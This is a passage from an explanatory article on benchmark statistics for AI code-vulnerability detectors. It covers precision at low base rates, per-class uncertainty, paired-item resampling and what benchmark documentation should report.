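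precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − t)).

The choice of detector can depend on π. Detector A is right on 90% of each class. Detector B finds only half the positive cases but is right on 99.5% of the negative ones:

| Share of positive cases | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 50% | 92% |
| 5% | 32% | 84% |
| 1% | 8% | 50% |

A has the higher balanced accuracy, at 90% against 75% for B. But if 1% of cases contain a flaw and each flag takes an hour of a developer's time, B may be more useful, even though it misses half the flaws. Evaluators should report both recall and precision so that readers can weigh missed flaws against time spent on false alarms.

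Reweighting works only if the test items in each class resemble the code the detector will be used on. PrimeVul's pairs don't meet this condition for benign code, because each benign function is nearly identical to a vulnerable one. Opus 4.8 flagged 55% of the repaired functions in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test, but it might flag far fewer ordinary ones. Predicting its false alarm rate in practice would require a separate random sample of benign functions.

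### Uncertainty for each class

A large test can still contain few items of one class. If a model's accuracy on n independent items is a, the standard error is √(a(1 − a) / n), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. For the first invented model, accuracy is 95% ± 1.5 points on the 820 yes items but 30% ± 6.7 points on the 180 no items. The margin for balanced accuracy is 3.4 points. If the 1,000 items were split evenly between yes and no, it would be 2.2 points.

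The first model beat the constant answer by only 13 items out of 1,000, which could easily be luck. But its balanced accuracy is 12.5 points above the floor, far more than luck would explain, so the model has some skill that its accuracy doesn't show.

When positive cases are rare, testing a detector requires a large sample of negative cases. If a detector raises no false alarms on 500 negative cases, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%. If 1% of cases are positive and the detector's recall is 90%, its precision could then be as low as 60%.

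Paired items aren't independent, so evaluators should resample whole pairs when they calculate a confidence interval. Cichoń and Dmitruk did this and found margins of error of about 5 points with 200 pairs and 2.5 points with 1,000. When they compared neighboring models in their six rankings, only 3 of 36 differences were clear.

Readers also need to know what an interval measures. Xu and colleagues report 97.97% ± 0.71 for o4-mini on easy cycle questions. They calculated the margin from scores under different prompts, graph formats and graph types, so it describes how much the score depends on those settings. A new sample of graphs could change the score by more.

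### What the documentation should state

A benchmark's documentation should give readers enough to recalculate the scores and check the floor:

- **Answer counts:** the number of items with each correct answer, in total and within each difficulty level, size and type.
- **Data quality:** how the designers obtained the key, the error rate in a checked sample, and the share of test items with copies in known training data.
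- **Version:** the exact set of items. PrimeVul's paired test set had 564 pairs in the original paper, for instance, but *VulTriage* and *Reva* used 435.
- **Baselines:** the majority baseline for each group of items, as well as the scores of question-blind systems and known shortcuts.
- **Grading:** whether the grader accepts every right answer, how often it makes each kind of mistake, and how it counts missing or unreadable responses.
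- **Results by class:** a confusion matrix for each model, or all four outcomes for paired items. Cichoń and Dmitruk advise against publishing a single-function score on its own.
- **Uncertainty:** an interval for each class and for the difference between any two models that the designers rank.
- **Expected use:** the share of positive cases in the intended setting, the source of that estimate, and each model's precision and recall at that rate.
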